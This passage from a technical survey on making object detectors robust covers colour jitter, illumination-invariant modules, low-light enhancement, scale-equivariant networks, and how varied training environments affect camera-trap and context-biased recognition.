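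Hue jitter therefore changes the apparent surface colour of objects but keeps their labels. It can teach a network to ignore a colour that defines the class, such as the red of a ripe strawberry. It made Watanabe and colleagues' robot arm confuse red and blue balls even under normal light.

Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) proposed a more realistic alternative in *Planckian Jitter*. The software picks a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, calculates the colour of light that an ideal glowing body gives off at that temperature, and scales the image's red, green and blue channels to match. It then varies brightness and contrast. The simulated light ranges from the orange of a household bulb to the blue of a clear sky, and a red fruit stays redder than its leaves.

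Zini and colleagues tested realistic colour jitter on networks that learn features without labels, by matching two altered copies of each image. A simple classifier using these features named 42.8% of flowers correctly, compared with 30.0% using features from ordinary jitter. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of everyday things, the realistic version did worse, at 47.3% compared with 59.9%. They explain that when colours change only mildly, a network can match the two copies by colour and has less need to learn shape. Detectors learn from labelled boxes, so this loss may be smaller for them.

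Ordinary jitter covers far more colours than realistic jitter but protected less against realistic changes of light. When Zini and colleagues recoloured photographs of birds, fruit and vegetables, accuracy with realistic jitter was nearly constant from 4,000 to 14,000 kelvin, while accuracy with ordinary jitter declined as the light moved away from white. Combining the two sets of features gave the best results under every light. Realistic jitter leaves out coloured spotlights, neon signs and sodium street lamps, however. It also tints traffic lights, which would not change colour with real daylight.

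### Correcting the colour of the light

People see a white page as white under both a lamp and a blue sky, which is called colour constancy. Cameras imitate this by estimating the colour of the light and dividing each channel by the matching value in the estimate. If the estimate is correct, in this case (1, 0.7, 0.4), the division recovers the original values of both surfaces exactly.

Estimating the colour of the light is the difficult part. A classic method assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey and divides each channel by its average. In the two-surface example, the first surface comes out as (1.5, 0.67, 0.67) under both white and orange light, so the method removes the effect of the light. But if the grey surface is the neighbour instead, the first surface comes out as (1.2, 0.67, 0.4), because the correction depends on what else is in the picture.

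The assumption fails badly when one colour fills the frame. As Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFE*, white light on a red surface produces the same image as red light on a white surface. Their method draws on several cues, including highlights, which spoil the cross-colour ratio but are useful here because a shiny spot reflects the light's own colour with little change. The method excludes pixels above 98% or below 2% of the maximum brightness, where saturation and noise make colours unreliable. In scenes of nearly one colour, its average error in the estimated light was 10% lower than that of the best earlier method. Lee and colleagues list scenes with several light sources and noisy night scenes among the problems researchers are still working on.

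### Brightening the image before detection

Another remedy is to brighten dark photographs with a program before giving them to the detector. Most tests use ExDark, a collection of 7,363 dark photographs with 12 classes of object. The score is AP50, the average precision when a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

Enhancement has given disappointing results. *FRBNet* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an AP50 of 71.0 for the detector YOLOv3 without enhancement, and 68.2, 68.5, 68.5 and 71.3 with four recent enhancement programs. *AMIEOD* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a different setup, reports changes of between −0.8 and +0.6 points. Enhancement did better on DarkFace, a set of night-time street photographs with many small faces, where two of the four programs improved YOLOv3 and the other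 two made it worse.

Programs that brighten dark images are designed to please human viewers or to match a well-lit photograph pixel by pixel. Smoothing away noise can remove the faint edges that a detector needs. *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) describes methods that turn parts of a face white or distort its structure. It also reports that scores on DarkFace drop substantially when a box must overlap the true one by 0.7, so placing boxes precisely is still difficult in the dark. A more basic reason to expect little from brightening is that a detector trained on dark images can learn to rescale their values itself, and rescaling adds no information.

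### Building the ratios into the network

Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, replaced a classifier's input with a map of edges. Their layer, called CIConv, can use several edge formulas from older research on colour. The most successful, called W, divides the change in brightness (and in two measures of colour) between neighbouring points by the brightness itself. Zhou, Dong and Chen (2025), in *LITA-GS*, give the short derivation. If uniform light of strength i falls on a matt surface of reflectance R, the recorded energy is E = iR, and

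(dE/dx) / E = (i dR/dx) / (iR) = (dR/dx) / R.

If the light falls to a tenth, an edge between pixel values of 40 and 60 becomes an edge between 4 and 6. The difference between the two values, divided by their average, is 0.4 in both cases.

Lengyel and colleagues trained classifiers only on daytime photographs of ten kinds of object and tested them on night-time photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

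| Network | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no colour jitter | 79.0 | 36.0 |
| Ordinary, colour jitter | 80.4 | 48.3 |
| CIConv with W, no colour jitter | 79.7 | 53.6 |
| CIConv with W, colour jitter | 81.5 | 59.7 |

At night, the built-in calculation helped more than jitter did, and the two together helped most. Accuracy was still 22 points lower at night than by day.

More invariance did not improve the result. The formula W is invariant only to the strength of the light. Three other formulas are also invariant to shading, and some of them to highlights or the colour of the light as well, but they scored between 50.5% and 53.4% at night. They miss edges between greyish surfaces and amplify noise in dark areas. Averaging over a wider area suppresses both noise and detail, so the layer also has to balance the two. Lengyel and colleagues let the network learn the width of this area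 from daytime images, and the learned width also worked best at night.

CIConv outputs a single channel of edges, so the rest of the network cannot use colour to distinguish a red surface from a green one. Simply adding the original colour image as an extra input reduced accuracy.

### Two modules for detectors

Hong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Look Around*, developed a module called YOLA that goes in front of an existing detector. It learns small filters for the log-ratio calculation:

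1. Take the logarithm of each colour channel.
2. Apply the same filter to two channels and subtract one result from the other. The shading is the same in both, so it cancels.
3. Shift the filter's weights so that they add up to zero. If the light multiplies every red value in a small patch by a, each logarithm rises by log a, and the output changes by log a times the sum of the weights, which is zero.
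4. Combine the results for all three pairs of channels with the original image, and pass them to the detector.

Because of the last step, the detector keeps the surface colours that CIConv discards. It can also still respond to the light in the original pixels, so the whole system is not invariant to lighting.

On ExDark, YOLA raised AP50 from 71.0 to 72.7 with YOLOv3 and from 72.5 to 75.2 with TOOD, a newer detector. In a further experiment with TOOD, a fixed edge filter scored 73.8, learned filters without the zero-sum rule scored 74.7, and learned filters with it scored 75.2. The rule therefore added only half a point. Even without the rule, subtracting one channel from another cancels any change in overall brightness, so the half point measures only the benefit of also cancelling the colour of the light, not the full benefit of invariance.

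Hong and colleagues also tried training without the module, penalizing features that changed with the lighting. This consistency training scored 71.6 with both detectors, slightly better than plain YOLOv3 and slightly worse than plain TOOD.

Sun and colleagues' module, FRBNet, tries to deal with the highlights that YOLA's formula leaves out. If D_C is the value from matt reflection and H_C is the relative strength of a highlight, the camera records

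I_C = D_C (1 + H_C),

and the log-ratio of red to green contains the leftover term log(1 + H_R) − log(1 + H_G). FRBNet converts the log-ratios into a sum of waves, from slow changes across the picture to fine detail. Light tends to vary slowly and object edges sharply, so the module removes the overall average and learns how strongly to weaken the other waves, according to their fineness and direction. Like YOLA, it then adds the result to the original image.

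The theory treats highlights as weak, with H_C below 1. The highlight in the earlier table adds 0.3 to a green value of 0.2, so H_C is 1.5. The glare of a headlight can be far stronger, and its sharp border contains fine detail that a filter cannot easily separate from the edges of objects. The filter could still learn something useful even if the theory is wrong. With YOLOv3, removing the ratio between channels lowered AP50 from 74.9 to 72.9, and replacing the learned wave filter with ordinary convolutions lowered it to between 72.3 and 73.0.

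### How large are the gains?

Huang and colleagues' AMIEOD trains one detector on each dark image and on three brightened versions of it. Two of those versions come from enhancers trained along with the detector. A second network then chooses which version to use for each new image. The table compares the three methods with plain training on ExDark.

| Method | Detector | AP50, plain training | AP50, with method | Gain |
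|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLA | YOLOv3 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 1.7 |
| YOLA | TOOD | 72.5 | 75.2 | 2.7 |
| FRBNet | YOLOv3 | 71.0 | 74.9 | 3.9 |
| FRBNet | TOOD | 72.5 | 75.4 | 2.9 |
| AMIEOD | YOLOv3 | 76.5 | 82.1 | 5.6 |

FRBNet's baseline already used colour jitter, so its gains are in addition to any from jitter. AMIEOD's gains can be compared with those of FRBNet and YOLA, but its scores can't, because Huang and colleagues used nearly twice as many training images and trained for longer. Their plain YOLOv3 scored 5.5 points more than the other plain YOLOv3, which is more than FRBNet's gain. YOLA gained 1.9 points in their setup, about the same as in the other one.

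The choice of detector matters as much as the choice of method. AMIEOD added 5.6 points to YOLOv3 but only 2.7 to YOLOv5s, 0.5 to YOLOv7 and 1.5 to a version of YOLOv9. FRBNet's lead over YOLA shrank from 2.2 points with YOLOv3 to 0.2 with TOOD. FRBNet's gains were sometimes larger on other datasets. It raised TOOD's AP50 on DarkFace from 57.0 to 65.1. On LIS, a set of dark indoor and outdoor scenes, it raised box average precision from 29.2 to 36.9, measured as an average over several overlap thresholds, which is stricter than AP50.

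All these detectors were trained on dark photographs, so their scores measure how well they work in the dark, not whether their output stays the same when the light changes. Hong and colleagues also trained and tested YOLA on ordinary COCO photographs, where average precision rose by 0.6 points, and on artificially brightened copies, where it rose by 0.7. Since the module also helps in good light, part of its benefit may come from supplying useful edges rather than from cancelling the effect of lighting.

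Liu and colleagues took detectors that use a camera's raw sensor data and changed the colour of the light, the exposure and the number of recording levels one at a time. Accuracy dropped sharply as each moved away from its training value. The processing inside an ordinary camera already removes some of this variation. On a darkened version of one dataset, a detector scored an AP50 of 76.7 on raw data and 83.9 on images after standard processing.

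### Repainting the scene in daylight

*Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to redraw dark scenes in even, neutral light. The generator can add detail that brightening cannot, because it has learned what objects usually look like. On ExDark, YOLOv3 scored 87.1 when trained and run on the redrawn images, compared with 73.6 to 76.6 for six other enhancement methods. The comparison doesn't include YOLOv3 without enhancement, but Huang and colleagues measured that at 76.5 with a similar number of training images, so the gain is probably about ten points.

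A second experiment comes closer to measuring insensitivity. Xu and colleagues trained a detector on clear daytime scenes from a simulated driving dataset and tested it in other conditions. The table gives AP50 in per cent.

| Condition | Original image | Redrawn image |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 54.4 | 80.7 |
| Rain | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| Overcast | 90.7 | 81.2 |
| Sunset | 90.5 | 81.0 |

The detector became almost completely insensitive to the conditions, scoring about 81 in all four. Its score rose by 26 points in fog but fell by more than nine where the original image was already clear. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to errors that the generator introduces, such as unnatural textures and altered lettering. They warn that the generator could also move the edge of an obstacle or add an obstacle that isn't there.

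Xu and colleagues therefore propose redrawing an image only when the detector's highest confidence score falls below 0.3. However, one clearly visible car can keep the score high while the detector misses a pedestrian. In a driving simulator at sunset, a car that used the original images hit 33% of the traffic cones in its way, and one that used redrawn images throughout hit 21%, about the same as in daylight. But when Xu and colleagues applied the rule to confidence scores recorded at sunset, it would have redrawn only 0.4% of frames. They have not yet tested the rule by using it to select images while the car drives.

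## Can a detector recognise the same object at any size?

A change of distance alters an object's image more predictably than a change of light does. In a pinhole camera, an idealised camera in which all the light passes through a single point, an object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height

h = F × H / Z,

where F is the focal length. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall is 170 pixels tall at 10 m and 17 pixels tall at 100 m. The distant person covers only a hundredth as many pixels. A doll 17 cm tall at 10 m is also 17 pixels tall, so apparent size alone cannot reveal real size.

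Near and far objects also change size by different factors when the camera moves. If it moves five metres forward, the nearby person doubles in height to 340 pixels, while the distant one grows to just 18. Enlarging the whole picture does not have this effect. Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*, call resizing the whole picture global scaling and resizing its parts separately local scaling. Most research on size has dealt with global scaling.

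### Why convolution misses a larger copy

A convolutional network slides filters across the image. Suppose one filter multiplies three neighbouring pixels by −1, 2 and −1 and adds the results. Centred on a one-pixel-wide line of white pixels (value 1) against black (value 0), it gives 2. If the line moves, the 2 moves with it. But at the centre of a line three pixels wide, the filter covers only white pixels and gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0.

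*Just a Matter of Scale?* (Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem of size with a plus-shaped pattern. A filter that matches the plus finds it anywhere in the image, but does not respond when the plus is twice as large. *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders, 2019) points out that convolution is equivariant to shifts by design but has no mechanism for changes of size. A network can learn more filters for larger patterns, but only if those patterns appear in the training images.

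### Resized images, pyramids and repeated filters

The simplest remedy is multi-scale training, which resizes the training photographs at random and multiplies the box coordinates by the same factor. This form of data augmentation trains the detector only at the sizes it samples. The network also has to use some of its filters for each size.

A detector that uses an image pyramid runs the same network on several resized copies of the image. A person 160 pixels tall is 40 pixels tall in a copy with a quarter of the width and height, so a network that can recognise 40-pixel people can find that person there. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, so even an endless series of smaller copies would add only a third of the original number of pixels (1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3). Finding people smaller than 40 pixels requires enlarged copies, which have many more pixels but no extra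 detail.

Feature pyramids avoid running the network repeatedly by using the feature maps it already produces. Most convolutional networks reduce the resolution of these maps several times. At an eighth of the original resolution, a filter three cells wide spans 24 pixels of the photograph. A detector can therefore detect small objects in the early maps and large ones in the later maps. However, the layers have different filters, so what the network learns about large dogs may not carry over to small ones.

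Other designs learn one filter and apply copies of it at several sizes. The method in *Scale equivariance in CNNs with vector fields* (2018) keeps the strongest response at each location, along with the filter size that produced it. Sosnovik and colleagues build their filters from a fixed set of mathematical patterns, which lets them calculate the resized versions.

Altstidl and colleagues compared nine networks, including an ordinary one, on icons, handwritten digits, traffic signs and aerial photographs. The objects came in 48 sizes, from 17 to 64 pixels across. Accuracy was generally high when the networks trained on all the sizes. When they trained on only a third of the sizes, most became less accurate as the test size got further from the training sizes, and none kept its accuracy when the difference was large.

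The three steadiest networks on the digits were an image pyramid and two new designs that repeat each filter at many sizes. The two new designs took 60 to 80 times as long to train as the ordinary network, and the pyramid took two to four times as long. Networks that came closer to exact scale equivariance tended to be more accurate, but the pyramid often beat networks designed for equivariance.

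### Filters that grow with the object

Scale-space theory, which dates from the 1960s, describes how an image changes as it is increasingly blurred by a Gaussian filter. This filter is a bell-shaped weighted average whose width is its standard deviation σ, in pixels. Let L(x; σ) be the image f after smoothing with this filter, and let f′ be the same image enlarged S times, so that f′(Sx) = f(x). Scale covariance can then be derived in three steps.

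1. Smooth the enlarged image with a filter S times as wide. Each point then averages over the same part of the scene as before, so L′(Sx; Sσ) = L(x; σ).
2. Take the n-th derivative, written ∂ⁿ, which measures how the smoothed image varies from point to point. Brightness changes S times more slowly per pixel in the enlarged image, so ∂ⁿL′(Sx; Sσ) = ∂ⁿL(x; σ) / Sⁿ.
3. Multiply each derivative by the n-th power of its filter's width. The factors of S cancel: (Sσ)ⁿ ∂ⁿL′(Sx; Sσ) = σⁿ ∂ⁿL(x; σ).

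The product σⁿ∂ⁿL is called a scale-normalised derivative. It has the same value at matching points of the two images if the filter is enlarged by the same factor as the image.

A network can be built from these derivatives, as *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2020) showed. Each filter is a weighted sum of scale-normalised derivatives, and training sets the weights. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, which makes deep networks easier to train. In simplified form, one layer computes

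M(x; σ) = max( 0, f(x) + Σₙ Cₙ σⁿ ∂ⁿL(x; σ) ),

where the Cₙ are the learned weights. (In two dimensions there are several derivatives of each order, each with its own weight.) Every term inside the brackets has the same value at matching points, so the result does too. The same argument then applies to the next layer, which takes this result as its input.

The full network consists of several copies, called scale channels, which share all their weights but start with different filter widths. If the image doubles in size, the response moves from the channel with width 1 to the channel with width 2, so the channels are covariant with size. The network scores each class by its largest response over all positions and channels. This score is the same for both images, which makes it invariant to size.

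In a scale-channel network, recognising objects at new sizes depends on treating every channel alike. If the last layer learned a separate weight for each channel, the training data would provide little basis for setting the weights for sizes it didn't include. *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (2021) tested two earlier ways of combining channels and found that one handled new sizes no better than an ordinary network, while the other had only limited success.

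### A blob at two sizes

A bright spot whose brightness follows a Gaussian curve makes the calculation concrete. Let the spot have a height of 1 and a width of s pixels. The Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in the two directions, responds strongly to spots. After smoothing with a filter of width σ and multiplication by σ², its magnitude at the centre of the spot is

2 s² σ² / (s² + σ²)².

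This is largest when σ = s, where it equals 2s⁴ / 4s⁴ = 1/2 for a spot of any width.

| Width of spot | Filter width 2 | Filter width 4 | Filter width 8 | Filter width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 8 pixels | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

When the spot doubles in width, the peak moves one column to the right but keeps its height. The peak's position gives the size of the spot, which a detector needs to set the bounding box, and its height can serve as a size-independent score. Without the factor σ², the peak responses would be 0.031 and 0.008, so the larger spot's response would be about a quarter as strong.

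The match is exact only if one of the filters fits each spot. A spot 5.7 pixels wide falls midway between filter widths 4 and 8, and its largest response is 0.44. If neighbouring filters differed by a factor of √2 instead of 2, the largest response would be at least 0.49 for any spot within the filters' range. The filters also have to cover the full range of spot sizes. With only widths 2 and 4, the larger spot's largest response would be 0.32.

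### Training at one size

Perzanowski and Lindeberg used six channels, with starting widths from 0.35 to 2 pixels, each √2 times the previous one. They trained the network on images of one size and tested it on images at nine sizes, from half to twice the training size. At the training size, accuracy was 94.3% on greyscale pictures of clothing, 92.2% to 92.5% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and 88.2% to 89.5% on STL-10 (larger photographs of similar subjects). The ranges cover three ways of combining the channels: the largest response, a smooth approximation to it and the average.

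Accuracy on the clothing images was nearly constant across all sizes, falling slightly at the small end. On STL-10, when the network used the largest response or the smooth approximation, accuracy held steady up to double size but fell by 9 to 11.5 percentage points at half size. On CIFAR-10, the network scored about 7 points higher at the training size than the version without shortcuts in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2024), and its accuracy varied less with size.

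Perzanowski and Lindeberg tested what the extra channels contributed by training single-channel versions of the network, which have no built-in way to handle a change of size. Their accuracy fell sharply above and below the training size. It fell less sharply on STL-10, possibly because its photographs already show objects at various sizes. In the full network, the channels that contributed most had wider filters when the images were larger, as the theory predicts.

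Built-in covariance need not reduce accuracy much at the original size. On unaltered STL-10 photographs, a single-channel version scored 89.4%, compared with 88.5% for WideResNet, an ordinary network with five times as many parameters. The network by Sosnovik and colleagues, which is about as large as WideResNet, scored 91.5%.

The new network was compared across all sizes with DISCO, another network designed for scale equivariance. On CIFAR-10, the larger version of DISCO was nearly 4 points more accurate than the new network at the training size, but it fell behind once the size differed by a factor of about √2. It also did worse on enlarged STL-10 images. Some of DISCO's errors on STL-10 arose because the test frames were twice as wide as the training frames. Cropping them to the training width raised accuracy at the original size by about 6 points for DISCO and 3 for the new network.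 Enlarging DISCO's input or reducing its resolution less between layers could add around 10 points for small objects, but usually lowered accuracy on large ones by about as much.

### When only the object changes size

These experiments resized whole images, including the background. To deal with local scaling, Rahman and colleagues developed a canonicaliser, which converts its input to a standard form and can be added to a network that has already been trained. For example, if a network recognises dogs best when they are 40 pixels tall, it helps to shrink an 80-pixel dog before the network processes it.

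The module works on the network's internal feature maps:

1. It predicts how the map has been warped, with some regions stretched and others squeezed.
2. It undoes that warp, uses the result to correct its prediction, and repeats this until the prediction stops changing.
3. The network's next layer processes the corrected map.
4. If the output has to follow the object, as an outline does, the module applies the warp again afterwards. For a class label, it omits this step.

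The method allows only warps without folds or tears, because those can be undone. Real changes of size can't always be undone, since an object that grows may hide another. The mathematical guarantee therefore covers an approximation of what happens in a scene.

Rahman and colleagues compared the canonicaliser with augmentation that randomly rescaled parts of the training images. In one test, networks read three-digit numbers in which each digit had its own size, from 0.4 to 2 times normal. The canonicaliser raised accuracy by 2.1 to 5.5 percentage points over augmentation in six networks, and more than halved the differences between each network's outputs on resized copies of an image.

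The improvement was much smaller on photographs. For this test, Rahman and colleagues cut the main object out of ImageNet pictures, filled the hole, and pasted the object back at 0.7 to 1.3 times its original size. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Swin, a widely used transformer.

| Version | Object at 0.7 | Object at 1.0 | Object at 1.3 | Average over seven sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
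| Original network | 74.66 | 79.55 | 78.53 | 77.94 |
| Resizing augmentation | 74.71 | 79.56 | 78.57 | 77.96 |
| Canonicaliser | 75.31 | 79.86 | 78.73 | 78.32 |

Shrinking the object lowered the original network's accuracy by 4.9 points, and the canonicaliser reduced this drop to 4.6 points. It also raised accuracy by 0.3 points on objects at their original size, so much of its gain was unrelated to size. In the four networks tested on photographs, outputs on resized copies became at most about 1% more consistent.

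Augmentation made almost no difference here, but this is weak evidence against it, because the random crops in standard ImageNet training already include objects at many sizes and the extra training used only 10,000 images.

A third test is closer to detection because the output had to change with the object. Three networks outlined two computer-generated objects that changed size independently. The canonicaliser improved the overlap between predicted and true outlines by 1.2 points on average over the best alternative, which combined augmentation with a penalty for outlines that did not change to match the image.

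### Lost detail, pixel grids and borders

Covariance cannot restore detail that the camera did not record. If a shirt has stripes two pixels wide at 10 m, they are a fifth of a pixel wide at 100 m, and each pixel records their average colour. A plain shirt of that colour would look the same. Enlarging the image would not bring back the stripes.

Small objects were harder than large ones in all these studies. Detectors also missed about twice as many objects when Zlotnikov and colleagues shrank the objects, but slightly fewer when they enlarged them.

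Lost detail does not explain every failure on small objects. The networks that Altstidl and colleagues trained on all sizes generally did well, so the small images must have contained most of the information needed for those tasks. A network trained only on large images may have learned to rely on fine details that vanish when the object shrinks. Training on smaller images can correct this.

The proof of scale covariance also assumes a continuous image with no edges and a channel for every filter width. With a finite set of channels whose widths are spaced by a factor of √2, covariance is exact only for enlargements by powers of √2, though the spot example suggests the error in between is small. The narrowest filters are a bigger problem, because a Gaussian 0.35 pixels wide is narrower than a single pixel and a pixel grid can represent it only crudely.

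Near the edge of a picture, a wide filter extends into an area with no pixel values. Perzanowski and Lindeberg filled that area with mirror images, which may have caused part of the drop in performance on half-size STL-10 photographs. They also removed about 10% of the original STL-10 photographs, including most of those that were blurred, badly lit or had a largely hidden object, conditions that a detector on a road has to deal with.

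### From one object to many

Nearly all this evidence comes from images with a single label, where the network can take one maximum over the whole picture. A detector has to keep separate maxima for separate objects. Perzanowski and Lindeberg outline a way to do this:

1. Keep the score for each class at every position and in every channel.
2. Smooth these scores slightly, then find points that score higher than all their neighbours in position and scale.
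3. Discard the weak ones.
4. Draw a circle round each remaining point, with a radius proportional to the filter width.
5. Where circles for the same class overlap strongly, keep the one with the highest score.

One test used collages of three pieces of clothing and a network trained only on single items at one size. The correct classes were among the strongest responses. When the clothes doubled in size, the circles marking them roughly doubled too, as a detector's boxes should. The network also produced false responses, such as a "shirt" at the buttons of a coat.

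The method also found the cats, dogs and car in three COCO photographs, but the strongest circles often surrounded a face or a headlight instead of the whole object. Converting the circles to bounding boxes would require a further step. Perzanowski and Lindeberg call the experiments a proof of concept and do not report average precision.

### Resizing or built-in covariance?

Built-in covariance has the clearest advantage when the model must detect objects at sizes missing from the training images. Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained the single-channel and multi-channel networks on the same images, with the same kind of filters, and only the multi-channel networks performed well at new sizes. But they did not test an ordinary network trained on resized copies of those images, so their results don't show that covariance works better than augmentation.

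For most detectors, an engineer can add the missing sizes to the training data by resizing photographs. The pinhole formula gives the range of sizes to cover, based on the distances at which the detector must work, and the correct boxes scale with the photograph. Altstidl and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary network trained this way can do well. Rahman and colleagues found a clear benefit beyond augmentation for digits, but a very small one for photographs.

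Shrinking a photograph can produce a more realistic training example than enlarging one. A shrunken photograph of a nearby car resembles a distant car, apart from haze and the camera's own blur, but an enlarged photograph of a distant car is blurrier than a real photograph of a nearby one. If most of the training objects are far away, a detector with built-in covariance may therefore detect close objects better than one trained on resized images. Testing this would require comparing the two detectors' average precision at each object size, with the same computing budget for both.

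## Does training in more varied environments help?

Data augmentation and built-in invariance handle changes that an engineer can describe in advance, such as dimmer light or a larger object. Photographs from many settings also include changes that nobody listed, such as unfamiliar vegetation or a different make of camera. An environment is a setting that data come from, such as one camera's location. Each environment has its own mix of images and labels, so the background may be strong evidence for a class in one environment and weak evidence in another.

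### How variety weakens a cue

In the earlier log-odds calculation, the background was right in 95% of the training images and the object cue in 85%, so the best rule followed the background whenever the two conflicted. Suppose an engineer doubles the training set by adding images from a second environment, where the background is right only half the time. The background is then right in 72.5% of the combined images, and its weight falls from 2.94 to 0.97. This is below the object cue's 1.73, so the best rule now follows the object whenever the two conflict. The rule switches once the new images make up 22% of the training set.

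The background still affects confidence. The rule's confidence in its answer is 94% when the background matches the object and 68% when it doesn't, so a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.7 would keep an object in its usual setting and discard the same object elsewhere. The background stops affecting confidence only when it predicts the object no better than chance in the pooled data.

Adding training environments does not reduce a detector's reliance on a cue that is equally reliable in all of them. If the background predicts the class correctly 95% of the time in each of a hundred environments, it also does so in the pooled data. Many wildlife cameras, for example, switch to infrared at night, so a nocturnal animal may appear in grey images at every site, and greyness remains evidence for that animal no matter how many sites researchers add. Varying the cue's reliability may not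 be enough either. In the coloured-digit task that Kamath and colleagues analysed, colour was more reliable in one training set than in the other, but it predicted the label better than shape did in both, so models trained in the ordinary way still relied on colour.

### More camera locations

Researchers can test the effect of location by leaving whole camera sites out of training. *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* (2020) did this with 47,279 images from 36 Canadian sites. Fergus (2026) reports in *Standing on Open Shoulders* that the study's best network was 95.6% accurate at the training sites and 68.7% accurate at new ones.

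Adding a few sites does not necessarily help. Beery and colleagues varied the number of training sites in the American Southwest and found that performance at new sites stopped changing once there were two. They expected the gap in performance between familiar and new sites to narrow only with far more than ten training sites. Neighbouring sites may have similar plants and light, so a third might barely change how well the background predicts the animal.

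Photographs by the public vary much more, because nearly every one shows a different place. *Automated location invariant animal detection in camera trap images* (2021) trained some detectors on such photographs and others on camera-trap images, then tested them all on camera-trap images from the Serengeti. Mean average precision was 82% to 89% for detectors trained on the public's photographs and 39% to 67% for those trained on camera-trap images. For warthogs, the scores were 89% and 54%, even though the camera-trap training images showed the same subspecies as the test images. The two kinds of photograph probably also differ in quality and in how much of the frame the animal fills, so the variety of places may not explain the whole difference.

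*Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (2026), a review of AI for wildlife cameras, found that performance losses at new sites are common and often severe, and that the exceptions were all models with broad training data. Classifiers trained on images from many places passed checks at hundreds of unseen stations. At one new site, a detector trained on a single location did no better than chance, while MegaDetector, a widely used animal detector with broad training data, worked well without adjustment.

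Models transfer to new places more easily when they only have to detect an animal than when they have to identify its species. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* (2020) trained one model to separate images of animals from empty frames and another to identify the species. The animal detection model was 91% to 94% accurate on datasets from three other countries or regions. The species model was 91% accurate in Saskatchewan but much less accurate elsewhere. In Missouri, its top five predictions included the correct species for only 65% of images.

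Many systems therefore use two stages. MegaDetector finds the animal, and a second network identifies the species from the cropped box, which contains little background. Fergus adapted the second stage to Britain by retraining DeepFaune, a classifier from a French consortium, on 42,719 cropped images. On 20,212 test images from a volunteer project, the adapted system was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the latest DeepFaune and 59.0% for SpeciesNet, a global classifier.

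Most of the adapted classifier's lead over DeepFaune came from DeepFaune's coarser labels, which group red and grey squirrels together as "squirrel". When Fergus scored both systems at DeepFaune's level of detail, DeepFaune was right 91.4% of the time, slightly more often than the adapted classifier. Retraining on only a tenth of the cropped images gave similar accuracy on the volunteers' photographs. The classifier's earlier broad training seems to matter more for new sites than the number of extra British images.

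*Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports that its detector of British mammals missed only 0.17% of animals, but warns that scores on images from the training pool routinely drop in new places. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a stricter test on three datasets that contributed no training images. The researchers searched for near-duplicates of training images and, where they could, calculated uncertainty by resampling whole camera sites, because images from one camera are not independent. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) notes that even at a fixed camera, seasons and changes in habitat alter the background enough to reduce accuracy substantially.

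### What web-scale data leave in place

The largest vision models train on hundreds of millions or billions of images. These images cover a very wide range of places, but the toasters in them are still nearly always in kitchens. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether large models depend on an object's usual neighbours.

They first used real COCO photographs. For each class, they ranked the other classes by normalised pointwise mutual information, the score that Zlotnikov and colleagues used for objects and scenes. They then compared photographs of the object with classes from the top fifth of its ranking against photographs of it with classes from the bottom fifth. All the models did worse when the object appeared with unusual partners. The gap was 5.4 percentage points for the best version of Co-DINO, a detector trained on labelled boxes, 6.3 for Grounding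 DINO, which searches for whatever a text describes, and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, a model trained on two billion images with captions. Detectors and classifiers are scored differently, so we can't tell from these figures which kind of model depends more on context.

Photographs with unusual partners may also be harder for other reasons, such as small or hidden objects. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated 5,523 artificial scenes in which they controlled the partners:

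1. They chose a main object and up to five partners, either typical or atypical.
2. A language model planned where each object should go and wrote a caption, although simple rules did the planning for some scenes.
3. An image generator drew the scene, and a segmentation model located the objects.
4. Other detectors looked for objects that nobody had asked for. The researchers rejected the scene or excluded those areas from scoring.

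The typical and atypical scenes contain equal numbers of intended objects, so crowding cannot explain the difference. In the scenes without partners, only the background varies. The table gives average precision for the detectors and, for the classifier, F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms.

| Model | No partners, typical | No partners, atypical | Four partners, typical | Four partners, atypical |
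|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, small version | 90.8 | 87.9 | 85.5 | 77.3 |
| Grounding DINO | 94.9 | 95.0 | 90.9 | 87.2 |
| DINOv3, retrained as a classifier | 91.3 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 48.0 |

The classifier's score nearly halved when the main object appeared beside unusual ones. The detectors' scores fell much less, perhaps because detectors have to find evidence for each object at a particular place in the image. Faulty drawings do not explain the classifier's result. In an early version of the test, people named 98.3% of the main objects when they stood alone and 97.3% when they stood beside objects never seen with them in COCO, while the classifier named 98.0% and 67.0%.

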